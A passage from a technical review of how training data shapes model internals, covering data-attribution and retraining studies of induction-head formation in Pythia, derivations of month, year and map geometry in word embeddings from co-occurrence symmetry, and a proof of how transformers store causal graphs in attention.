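$$I_{\mathrm{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f(\theta, D).$$

$\theta_h$ contains only the weights of the head, and $L(z)$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the training sample $z$. $D$ is a set of artificial test sequences, and $f$ measures how well the head performs its function on them. $\hat H_{\theta_h}$ approximates the Hessian for the head's weights alone. The exact matrix would be far too large, so the researchers build the approximation from the statistics of each weight matrix's inputs and output gradients.

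For an induction head, the test sequences repeat blocks of random tokens, and $f$ is how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the head's average attention to the preceding token, and only the query and key weights count.

Researchers first use a measure such as the prefix-matching score to find a head and the stretch of training in which it forms. They then compute the influence of every training sample in that stretch. Finally, they examine the top-ranked samples and retrain the model with those samples deleted or repeated.

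### Retraining without the top samples, or with more of them

Chen, Luo and Pan used counterfactual retraining on the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They kept the original settings, random seeds and data order. In the 14-million-parameter model, the induction head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so they ranked all 1,024,000 samples from that window and selected the top 100,000. They deleted samples by masking their gradients, so that the samples had no effect on the weights. They repeated samples by inserting extra copies, which for this model they did at step 900.

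Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the formation of both induction heads and previous-token heads, and repeating them sped it up. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. Chen, Luo and Pan say they changed at most 10% of the samples in the window, not in the whole training run. But in the 160-million-parameter model, the 100,000 samples they repeated were about 12% of the window.

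The top-ranked samples contained a lot of repetition. They included an XML file of colour settings with long identical strings, LaTeX formulas, program code, database rows and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". An induction head lowers the loss on text like this. But samples chosen to match the top-ranked ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, source and variety sped up the head's formation less than the top-ranked samples did.

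Among samples with positive influence, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. These high-influence samples were spread evenly through the window, so a sudden batch of repetitive text cannot explain why the head formed suddenly. The researchers also replaced the samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence samples from the early, middle and late parts of the window. Samples from all three parts raised the induction score more than random samples did. This fits the explanation of the sudden change that Singh and colleagues drew from their clamping experiments.

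As a further test, Chen, Luo and Pan made artificial text with the same kinds of repetition. They gave the top 2,000 samples from the smallest model to the large language model DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They added this text to the training data for all four models.

| Model | Induction score, normal training | Induction score, with synthetic text |
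|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The scores, taken at the end of each window, suggest that the structure of the text matters more than its meaning. Oddly, templates from the 160-million-parameter model's own top samples raised its score only to 0.521. Because the comparison is with normal training, it does not show how much inserting some other text would have changed the scores of the three larger models. In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than natural high-influence text when the researchers inserted up to 50,000 samples, but natural text worked better at 100,000, which they attribute to the limited variety of the templates.

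### Whether the samples are necessary

Chen, Luo and Pan describe the deletions as a test of whether the samples are necessary for the head and the repetitions as a test of whether they are sufficient. The results support neither claim in the literal sense. The altered and unaltered runs eventually reached similar induction scores, so the head could form without the deleted samples. The repeated samples changed how fast the head formed, but because they were added to the normal data, the experiment could not show that they would produce the head on their own.

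A simple growth equation illustrates the difference. Let $x$ be the strength of the head, from 0 to 1, and let $r$ measure how strongly the data favours it:

$$\dot x = r\,x(1-x), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting strength and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the head reaches half strength. Halving $r$ doubles this time, but $x$ still ends up at 1. The head fails to form only if $r$ falls to zero. Deleting some of the repetitive samples would lower $r$, but the repetition in the remaining text would keep it above zero.

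Chen, Luo and Pan also masked the gradients of 95% of the samples, and the induction score still rose noticeably. They conclude that the head forms through steady accumulation and does not depend on a few special samples. But they chose the 95% at random, so the remaining 5% would contain about the same proportion of repetitive text as the full set. Its average gradient should therefore point in roughly the same direction, with more noise. This makes the result weak evidence about whether the head would form without repetition.

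Finding that out requires removing the repetition itself. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) came close to this in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They estimated how giving more weight to each token would change the shape of the loss around each attention head. One pattern in these estimates picked out tokens that complete a sequence from earlier in the text. They then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training, with four runs for each setting.

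When the tokens' weight was zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of four, they formed sooner, and the model often had three of them, while normal models typically had one. Repetition therefore seems close to necessary for these heads to form in this model, although no particular tenth of the samples is necessary. Changing the data can also affect how many heads form, as well as how soon.

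Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found something similar in models with a billion parameters. They left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. Only one of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in the altered run, compared with 12 in normal training.

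After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control run that excluded the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop was due to which tokens were excluded, not how many.

Even so, some prefix matching remained. Previous-token heads may form because they are useful for other things, such as joining fragments of a word, and later heads can then use their output. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads into an untrained copy of the network. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so a weak tendency towards prefix matching may come from the random starting weights.

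The effect of the same data can also depend on when the network trains on it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* moved samples from different stages into one window, whereas *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) put extra weight on induction tokens at different stages. Adding the weight too early delayed induction heads or stopped stable ones from forming, but adding it later made them form as early as step 5,000 instead of around step 7,000.

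Changing only the early part of training can have lasting effects. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the training text the same but ordered the early part according to signals of circuit formation. After ordinary training had continued to 100 billion tokens, the model was still better at predicting text overall, particularly mathematics and code, but no better on web text. By contrast, briefly suppressing syntactic attention in BERT gave an advantage that faded.

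### When one change in the data affects several mechanisms

Retraining also changed how much the Pythia models benefited from context. Chen, Luo and Pan measured this on Wikipedia articles as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. Deleting the high-influence samples made this form of in-context learning worse, and repeating them made it better. The researchers call this direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, although they accept that hidden confounders are possible.

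The evidence is less direct than that because the experiment changed the data, which could affect induction heads and in-context learning by separate routes. Repetitive text might also train other heads, or MLPs, that help a model reuse earlier text. One could test this by adding the repetitive samples while clamping the induction heads' attention, as Singh and colleagues did in their smaller network, and checking whether in-context learning still improves.

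The score also mostly measures copying. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, the usual score, the difference between the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, rose suddenly in normal training and got worse in the model that had no training signal for copying. When they left out positions where copying would give the right answer, the sudden rise disappeared from the normal run and the two models had similar scores. The same problem affects the score that Olsson and colleagues used to connect induction heads with in-context learning.

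Şahin and colleagues then tested tasks in which the model has to work out a rule from examples, such as giving the capital of a country after seeing five other countries with their capitals. Across 34 tasks, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When the researchers excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. This form of in-context learning therefore does not need the usual burst of induction heads. The main comparison uses one run of each model, but two further seeds showed similar trends.

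The Pythia experiment gives reasonable evidence that induction heads and copying from context develop together, but much weaker evidence about in-context learning in general.

Data can also determine which mechanism a network learns. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data on which a simpler rule also worked perfectly. That rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They then added examples that both rules classify the same way, so the data still fit both rules. With one set of additions, all 100 retrained models learned to count brackets. With another, more models learned to check the nesting than had done so on the original data.

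### How far to trust the influence estimates

Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment also shows how such estimates can go wrong. Their method, like an influence function, estimates the effect of a very small change in the data. They expected the second set of examples to make the counting rule more complex, as measured by the local learning coefficient, so that models would be less likely to learn it. Instead, it made both rules simpler, especially the nesting rule. The models shifted in the intended direction, but for a different reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the estimate to hold.

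*Mechanistic Data Attribution* has the same difficulty, since deleting 100,000 samples is not a small change. Its derivation also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither is likely while a head is forming. Restricting the formula to one head also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a sample helps an induction head mainly by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on.

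Retraining makes up for some of these weaknesses. If the selected samples make a head form faster and random samples don't, the ranking is useful even if the individual scores are inaccurate. The claim that 10% of the samples account for up to half of the influence is harder to trust, because it comes from adding up the scores. Retraining at this scale is also expensive. Chen, Luo and Pan ranked the samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain the models. The top samples again contained repeated structures, such as tables and lists of similar phrases, but nobody has tested whether removing them would make the heads form more slowly.

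Following a single head can be misleading too. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the interventions made some induction heads much weaker while others grew stronger. Heads can also change roles in ordinary training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which tracked models with about a billion parameters, reports that one of a Pythia model's two strongest induction heads when they formed had almost stopped behaving like an induction head by the end of training. A change in the data might therefore affect which head does the copying without much affecting the model's ability to copy.

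## Months, years and maps: from word co-occurrence to geometry

Retraining a model without repeated text can show that induction heads depend on repetition, but it does not derive a head's weights from that repetition. Researchers can do this kind of derivation for word embedding models, which are much simpler than transformers. They use how often words appear together to calculate the arrangement of vectors that training will produce.

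The geometric arrangements to be explained had been found in large language models. The vectors for the twelve months, plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, lie on a circle in calendar order. The vectors for historical years lie on a long curve with "ripples", meaning that it keeps bending into further dimensions. A linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. A circle is convenient for working out which month comes five months after November, and networks trained on modular addition also develop sines and cosines, but usefulness alone does not explain how training produced the circle.

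*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces all three shapes to one pattern in the data: how often two months, years or places appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in time or space.

### A target for every pair of words

A word embedding model gives each word a single vector $w_i$, whatever sentence the word appears in. During training, the best-known method, word2vec, raises the inner product $w_i \cdot w_j$ of two words that occur close together in the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. The vectors can therefore reflect only how often pairs of words occur together.

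Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur within the same short window of text. If words were scattered independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures how far each pair departs from that:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)}.$$

Two words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict have an entry of 0.67, and two that never occur together have an entry of −2, the lowest possible value. An older measure of association, pointwise mutual information (PMI), takes the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$. It gives nearly the same value for the first pair, 0.69, but minus infinity for the second.

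The matrix $M^\star$ comes out of the training loss. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, began with the two terms in word2vec's loss, $\log(1+e^{-x})$ for observed pairs and $\log(1+e^{x})$ for random ones, where $x = w_i \cdot w_j$. They replaced each term with its Taylor approximation around zero, up to $x^2$. Apart from constants and weighting factors, each pair of words then contributes

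$$P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4} - x\right) + P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4} + x\right).$$

This is lowest when $x = M^\star_{ij}$, so every pair of words has its own target for the inner product. If training also weights the pairs so that they all count equally, the whole loss becomes

$$L = \frac14 \sum_{i,j}\left(w_i\cdot w_j - M^\star_{ij}\right)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The vectors cannot match all these targets, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, while each vector might have only 200 entries. The best compromise uses the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector $v$ assigns a number to every word, and multiplying by the matrix only rescales those numbers, $M^\star v = \lambda v$, where the scale factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. With $d$ dimensions, the loss is lowest when we keep the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as long as these are positive.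 Up to a rotation, which leaves inner products unchanged, the $k$th coordinate of word $i$ is then $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k(i)$.

Earlier researchers had shown that word2vec would reproduce the PMI matrix exactly if its vectors had enough dimensions. In practice they never do, and it was unclear which approximation training would find.

### The order in which directions appear

So far this describes the end of training, which one could reach by factorising $M^\star$ directly. The 2025 paper also solves for the path. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the word vectors. In suitable units of time, gradient flow gives

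$$\dot W = \tfrac12\left(M^\star - WW^\top\right)W.$$

If the columns of $W$ already point along eigenvectors of $M^\star$, this separates into one equation per eigenvector. Writing $c_k$ for the squared size of the embeddings along the $k$th one,

$$\dot c_k = c_k(\lambda_k - c_k), \qquad \tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{c_k(0)}.$$

Each $c_k$ grows exponentially at the rate $\lambda_k$ while it is small, reaches about half its final value at time $\tau_k$, and levels off at $\lambda_k$. An induction head growing in proportion to its own strength would follow the same S-shaped curve, but its growth rate was assumed, whereas $\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue that can be calculated from the text before training begins.

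Directions with larger eigenvalues grow sooner. If every $c_k$ starts at 0.0001, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9 reaches half its final size at about $t = 10$, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.3 at about $t = 27$. The loss falls in steps as one direction after another grows, so stopping training early has much the same effect as giving the vectors fewer dimensions.

Real training starts from random weights, which do not point along the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that if these weights are very small, they line up with the eigenvectors while the embeddings are still tiny, after which the equation for $c_k$ applies. They derive this by discarding terms that become small and showing that those terms stay small, but they leave a fully rigorous derivation to future work.

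Their solution also assumes gradient flow on the population gradient, the Taylor approximation, equal weighting of pairs and one vector per word, whereas word2vec trains separate vectors for a word as the centre of a window and as part of the context. To test these simplifications, they trained both the simplified version and ordinary word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The directions grew similarly in both, and the predicted times were close even though the experiments used small batches and ordinary step sizes. Changing one assumption at a time showed that the Taylor approximation hardly affects the order of learning. The directions separate cleanly mainly because of the equal weighting, and in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly.

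The final vectors were similar too. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec scored 68.0%, the simplified version 65.1%, and direct factorisation of $M^\star$ 66.3%. Factorising the PMI matrix scored only 8.4%, because the best least-squares fit uses much of its capacity on pairs that almost never occur together.

Some of the early directions are easy to interpret. The first separates out personal names, which are common in Wikipedia's biographies, and the next two concern government and geography. By the hundredth, the words closest to a direction no longer have an obvious theme.

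### Why the seasons form a circle

Finding the eigenvectors of a matrix taken from Wikipedia generally requires a computer, and the result need not have any recognisable form. If co-occurrence depends only on distance, though, one can find them by hand. Karkada and colleagues give each word $i$ in a group a position $x_i$ on a shared scale, such as the time of year, and assume

$$M^\star_{ij} = C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

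for some function $C$. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. January and March would occur together as much as June and August, after allowing for how common each month is.

Take the four seasons, with invented values of 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbours and 0.1 for opposites. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

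$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant. Its eigenvectors are:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
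| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

Researchers usually subtract the average vector before plotting, which removes the constant pattern. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 then account for most of the variation. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by $\sqrt{0.9}$ puts winter at $(0.67, 0)$, spring at $(0, 0.67)$, summer at $(-0.67, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -0.67)$. All four lie on a circle in seasonal order. The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal.

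The alternating pattern adds a third coordinate, which is 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a saddle. The months form the same shape in embeddings from Wikipedia.

The symmetry guarantees these patterns but not the order of their eigenvalues. If opposite seasons had a value of 0.4 and neighbours 0.1, the eigenvalue would be 1.2 for the alternating pattern and 0.6 for the other two. The main direction would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, and the circle would be a minor feature. Co-occurrence has to decline fairly smoothly with distance for the circle to dominate.

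The same calculation works for any number $N$ of evenly spaced words on a closed cycle. Try an eigenvector whose $j$th entry is the complex wave $e^{\mathrm{i}\theta j}$, where $\theta$ is a multiple of $2\pi/N$, and write $C(a)$ for the entry of two words that are $a$ places apart. Multiplying by the matrix gives

$$\sum_j C(j-m)\,e^{\mathrm{i}\theta j} = \left(\sum_a C(a)\,e^{\mathrm{i}\theta a}\right)e^{\mathrm{i}\theta m}.$$

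The result is the wave multiplied by the sum in brackets, so that sum is the wave's eigenvalue. Because $C(a) = C(-a)$, the waves for $\theta$ and $-\theta$ have the same eigenvalue, so one can combine them into a cosine and a sine. Plotting the cosine against the sine gives a circle.

### From months to years and maps

In Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, counted both ways around the year. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and $C$ declines as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, then with many evenly spaced words the squared size of a wave is proportional to

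$$\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}, \qquad k = \pi n,$$

where $n$ is the number of cycles per year. Slow waves are largest, so the first two directions show the circle. When $\sigma$ is 1 or more, the wave with two cycles per year has roughly a quarter of the squared size of the wave with one.

The sequence of historical years has a beginning and an end, so its matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues therefore use a different proof, which depends on the exponential form and treats the years as a continuous line. An exponential decay satisfies a simple differential equation, so finding the eigenvectors means solving the equation of a vibrating string, $\phi'' = -k^2\phi$, up to an added constant. The solutions are again sines and cosines, but the conditions at the two ends determine the allowed values of $k$, which are no longer whole multiples of a basic frequency.

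The slowest wave runs from the early years to the late ones, turning back slightly near the ends. The next slowest separates the middle years from the earliest and latest. Together they trace an open loop, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Plotting any two waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically.

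Places on a map vary in two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so the researchers computed these eigenvectors numerically. For the 48 contiguous US states, they used a function that decays exponentially with the distance between states, choosing its parameters by eye. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country.

### Comparing the predictions with real models

Karkada and colleagues built $M^\star$ from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The embeddings matched the predicted circle for months and the open loop for years. When the researchers treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted Lissajous curves.

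The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars. So many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that co-occurrence there no longer depends only on the time between two dates. The curves are distorted where this symmetry fails, which supports the explanation that the symmetry produces their shape.

The theory's predictions were about right for the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually wrong for their absolute sizes. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, but roughly half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative.

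They computed these embeddings by factorising $M^\star$, without gradient descent. The tests therefore cover only the step from text statistics to geometry, and the link to training depends on the 2025 results.

The researchers also examined the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve. The leading patterns for US states also resembled the theory's predictions, both in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces vectors for whole texts.

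Gemma's vectors also contain structure unrelated to time or place. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935, which differ in only one digit, have unusually similar vectors. The strongest pattern in its vectors for the states separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and the researchers left this pattern out of the comparison.

### Why a linear probe can read a date or a position

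A linear probe can only add up the coordinates of a vector with fixed weights. It may seem surprising that this recovers a date from a curve made of waves. But a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For positions between −1 and 1 on a closed cycle,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \dots\right).$$

If the embeddings contain only the $R$ slowest frequencies, the best probe computes the first $R$ terms. The share of the variance in $x$ that it misses is

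$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n>R}\frac{1}{n^2} \le \frac{6}{\pi^2 R}.$$

One frequency leaves 39% unexplained and five leave 11%. On a two-dimensional map, the bound falls only as one over the square root of the number of directions used, because each level of detail has many more patterns.

Karkada and colleagues tested the rate on Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, fitting each probe to 60 of them. The error on those years fell roughly as predicted, although the theorem covers only closed cycles and years do not form one.

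A probe would recover latitude even from word vectors trained only to match co-occurrence, if nearby places appear together more often. Recovering latitude from a language model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned a map for some purpose.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The circle of months can form without information about how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set $M^\star_{ij}$ to zero for every pair of months, as though months occurred together only by chance, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the full vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

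The months get their positions from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. To see how this affects the geometry, write the eigenvector equation for a single word:

$$v(i) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j M^\star_{ij}\,v(j).$$

January's coordinate is a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary. If a thousand words vary with the season, deleting the months removes only 12 of the thousand seasonal terms, and the rest still put January close to December.

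A simple model makes this precise. Let $t$ be the time of year, and suppose each seasonal word has a favourite time $t_i$, around which it becomes more common:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left[1 + g(t - t_i)\right].$$

If words occur independently once $t$ is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\left[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\right],$$

where $K$ comes from the overlap between the two words' seasonal curves. Co-occurrence now depends only on the separation in time, so the hidden variable $t$ produces the symmetry that the earlier argument had to assume. The model does assume that every word has the same seasonal curve $g$, and that the favourite times are spread evenly over the year.

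In this model, the largest eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the 12-by-12 block, whose entries lie between −2 and 2, can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, however many seasonal words there are. For a fixed embedding dimension, standard results on perturbed matrices therefore guarantee that the deletion hardly changes the leading eigenvectors once there are enough seasonal words. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, the simple theory predicts that they would reproduce the zeros in the deleted block and lose the circle.

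Smaller experiments are consistent with this. The 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months without any month-month co-occurrence. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" put the months in the wrong order. Adding more words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings varied with those of the months, so their success is not surprising. The test on the full vocabulary is better evidence because it involved no such selection.

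Deleting the most influential samples for an induction head only delayed its formation, because plenty of repetition remained. The circle of months survives for a similar reason, but here the theory also indicates that destroying it would require removing the seasonal signal from the rest of the vocabulary as well. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model to test that. They compare their deletion to removing every sentence that mentions two months, but removing sentences would also change how often each month occurs with "ski" or "beach".

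### Analogies as a case with yes-or-no variables

Researchers had already seen this kind of robustness in analogies. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", so the four words form a rough parallelogram. A 2020 experiment found that analogies like this survive when the sentences containing their word pairs are removed from the corpus.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the parallelogram with hidden variables that take two values. Each word has a list of attributes such as royal or not and male or female, written $a_k = \pm 1$, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, where both values of each attribute are equally common,

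$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \prod_k\left(1 + s_k\,a_k(i)\,a_k(j)\right),$$

where $s_k$ is the strength of attribute $k$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \text{constant} + \sum_k \beta_k\,a_k(i)\,a_k(j), \qquad \beta_k = \frac12\ln\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is an inner product between vectors with entries $\sqrt{\beta_k}\,a_k$. Each attribute has its own direction. Going from "king" to "man" or from "queen" to "woman" changes only the royal coordinate, so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

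The logarithm matters because multiplying out the original product also gives terms in which two attributes appear together. These terms create a further coordinate equal to royal times male, which is 1 for "king", −1 for "man", 1 for "woman" and −1 for "queen". "King" minus "man" plus "woman" therefore comes to 3, far from the −1 of "queen". In low dimensions these extra coordinates have little effect, because their eigenvalues are small when the attributes are weak, but as the dimension grows they make the analogy fail. On a test of 19,544 analogies with vectors from Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that a slightly adjusted logarithm of the ratio always worked better than the ratio itself.

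Their parallelograms also persisted despite random noise in the co-occurrences, and with a vocabulary containing only 15% of the possible combinations of attributes. Real analogies are less exact than the model. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics* found that each family of difference vectors, such as "went" minus "going", shares a common direction with a lot of noise around it. The shared part comes mostly from a few leading eigenvectors. As dimensions are added, the embeddings first capture more of this part and later add mostly noise. Given the link between dimension and training time, the same should happen as a large embedding model trains.

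The same word vectors can contain both analogies and circles. If each word has a season and a set of yes-or-no attributes, and these affect co-occurrence independently, the PMI matrix is the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part. The two parts have separate eigenvectors, so the months still form a circle in the seasonal directions. This account doesn't cover all geometry, including how hierarchical concepts, such as animals and their species, are arranged.

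### How far this explains transformers

The theorems apply to word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is that the finished model has shapes similar to the predicted ones. A transformer trained to predict the next token learns from whole sequences, while $M^\star$ contains only pairwise statistics. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so pairwise statistics may shape the vectors that later computation uses. This is plausible, but they did not track the circle through Gemma's training. Checkpoints could show whether the slow waves appear first, as the equation for $c_k$ would suggest.

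*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) brings the theory a little closer to language models by analysing next-token prediction in a simplified model. In this model, concepts correspond to principal components of the training data's statistics. With a squared loss, the components emerge at different times, but with a weighted version of that loss, they all emerge together. The order of learning may therefore depend on the loss as well as the text. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, for which such exact solutions are generally unavailable.

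In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle of months because the same vector also represents the verb "may". The researchers excluded it when computing the axes for their plots. Gemma has the same distortion in every layer when the prompt is just the name of a month. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer and "May" moves towards its place on the circle. Attention must be bringing in information from the earlier words that identifies "May" as the month. The theory derives the circle from co-occurrence, but it doesn't include attention, so it cannot derive how training produced this correction.

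## How gradient descent stores a causal graph in an attention matrix

Statistics about pairs of tokens can also explain how some attention weights form. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study sequences in which each token depends on one particular earlier token. They prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer encodes these dependencies in the first layer's attention scores. When every token depends on the one just before it, the trained network is an induction head.

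### A fixed graph and changing probabilities

Each sequence has $T$ tokens from an alphabet of $S$ symbols. A hidden graph, the same for all sequences, links the positions. Each position $i$ has at most one parent, an earlier position $p(i)$, and the token at $i$ depends on the token at $p(i)$. Positions without a parent are roots.

For each sequence, however, the researchers draw a new table of probabilities $\pi$, where $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a position holds token $s'$ if its parent holds $s$. They fill in the positions in order. A root gets a token from $\mu_\pi$, the long-run token frequencies that $\pi$ produces, and any other position $i$ gets one from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_{p(i)})$. They instead choose the last token $s_T$ uniformly at random, and the network has to predict one more token, drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_T)$.

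Suppose the graph pairs up the positions, so that position 2 depends on position 1, position 4 on position 3, and so on. In the sequence 3 7 5 2 8 1 5, the best prediction for the next token is 2, because the earlier 5 led to a 2. This prediction depends on the link between positions 3 and 4, which the network can store in its weights because the graph never changes. The network has to get the link between 5 and 2 from the sequence itself.

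### The simplified transformer

Nichani and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers without MLPs, in a form they call disentangled. Each head appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the outputs of different heads never overlap. A single matrix replaces the query and key matrices, and the final output matrix absorbs the value matrices. With enough dimensions, ordinary attention-only transformers can compute the same functions as disentangled ones, but gradient descent may not change both in the same way.

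After training, only three blocks of weights were large. The first block, in the first layer, held the scores between pairs of positions, which matched the graph. The second block, in the second layer, compared the last token with the token each position had fetched from its parent. The third block sent the attended token to the output. For the proof, the researchers set all other weights to zero, fixed the output block, and trained the first two.

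Let $A_{ij}$ be the first-layer attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ the attention weight after the softmax. These depend only on the positions, not on the tokens. The network computes

$$m_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[s_j = s_T], \qquad b_i = \frac{e^{\beta m_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta m_k}}, \qquad f(s') = \sum_i b_i\,\mathbf 1[s_i = s'].$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so $m_i$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that falls on copies of the last token. The second layer's attention weights $b_i$ are largest where this share is high, and the layer predicts the tokens at those positions. If each position attended only to its parent and $\beta$ were very large, $f(s')$ would be the fraction of positions in this sequence with parent token $s_T$ whose own token is $s'$. The second layer's trainable weights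 form an $S \times S$ matrix, but the symmetry of the task makes the matrix act like the single number $\beta$.

Training starts with every $A_{ij}$ at zero, so each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the positions before it. The second layer starts with a tiny positive value $\beta_0$. Gradient descent changes only the first layer in stage 1 and only the second layer in stage 2, using the population gradient in both.

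### What the proof assumes

The assumptions about the data share one constant, $\gamma > 0$.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Every transition probability is above $\gamma/S$ | Every token keeps occurring, and dependence fades with distance |
| $\sum_s \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) - \mu_\pi \rVert^2 \ge \gamma^2/S$ | A parent always carries some information about its child |
| Relabelling the tokens leaves the distribution of $\pi$ unchanged | The second layer reduces to one number |
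| Each transition probability averages $1/S$ over the draws of $\pi$ | A position gains nothing by attending to itself |
| At least a share $\gamma$ of the positions have a parent | Each sequence contains enough transitions |
| The effective length is at least some polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$ | Frequencies within a sequence are close to their true values |

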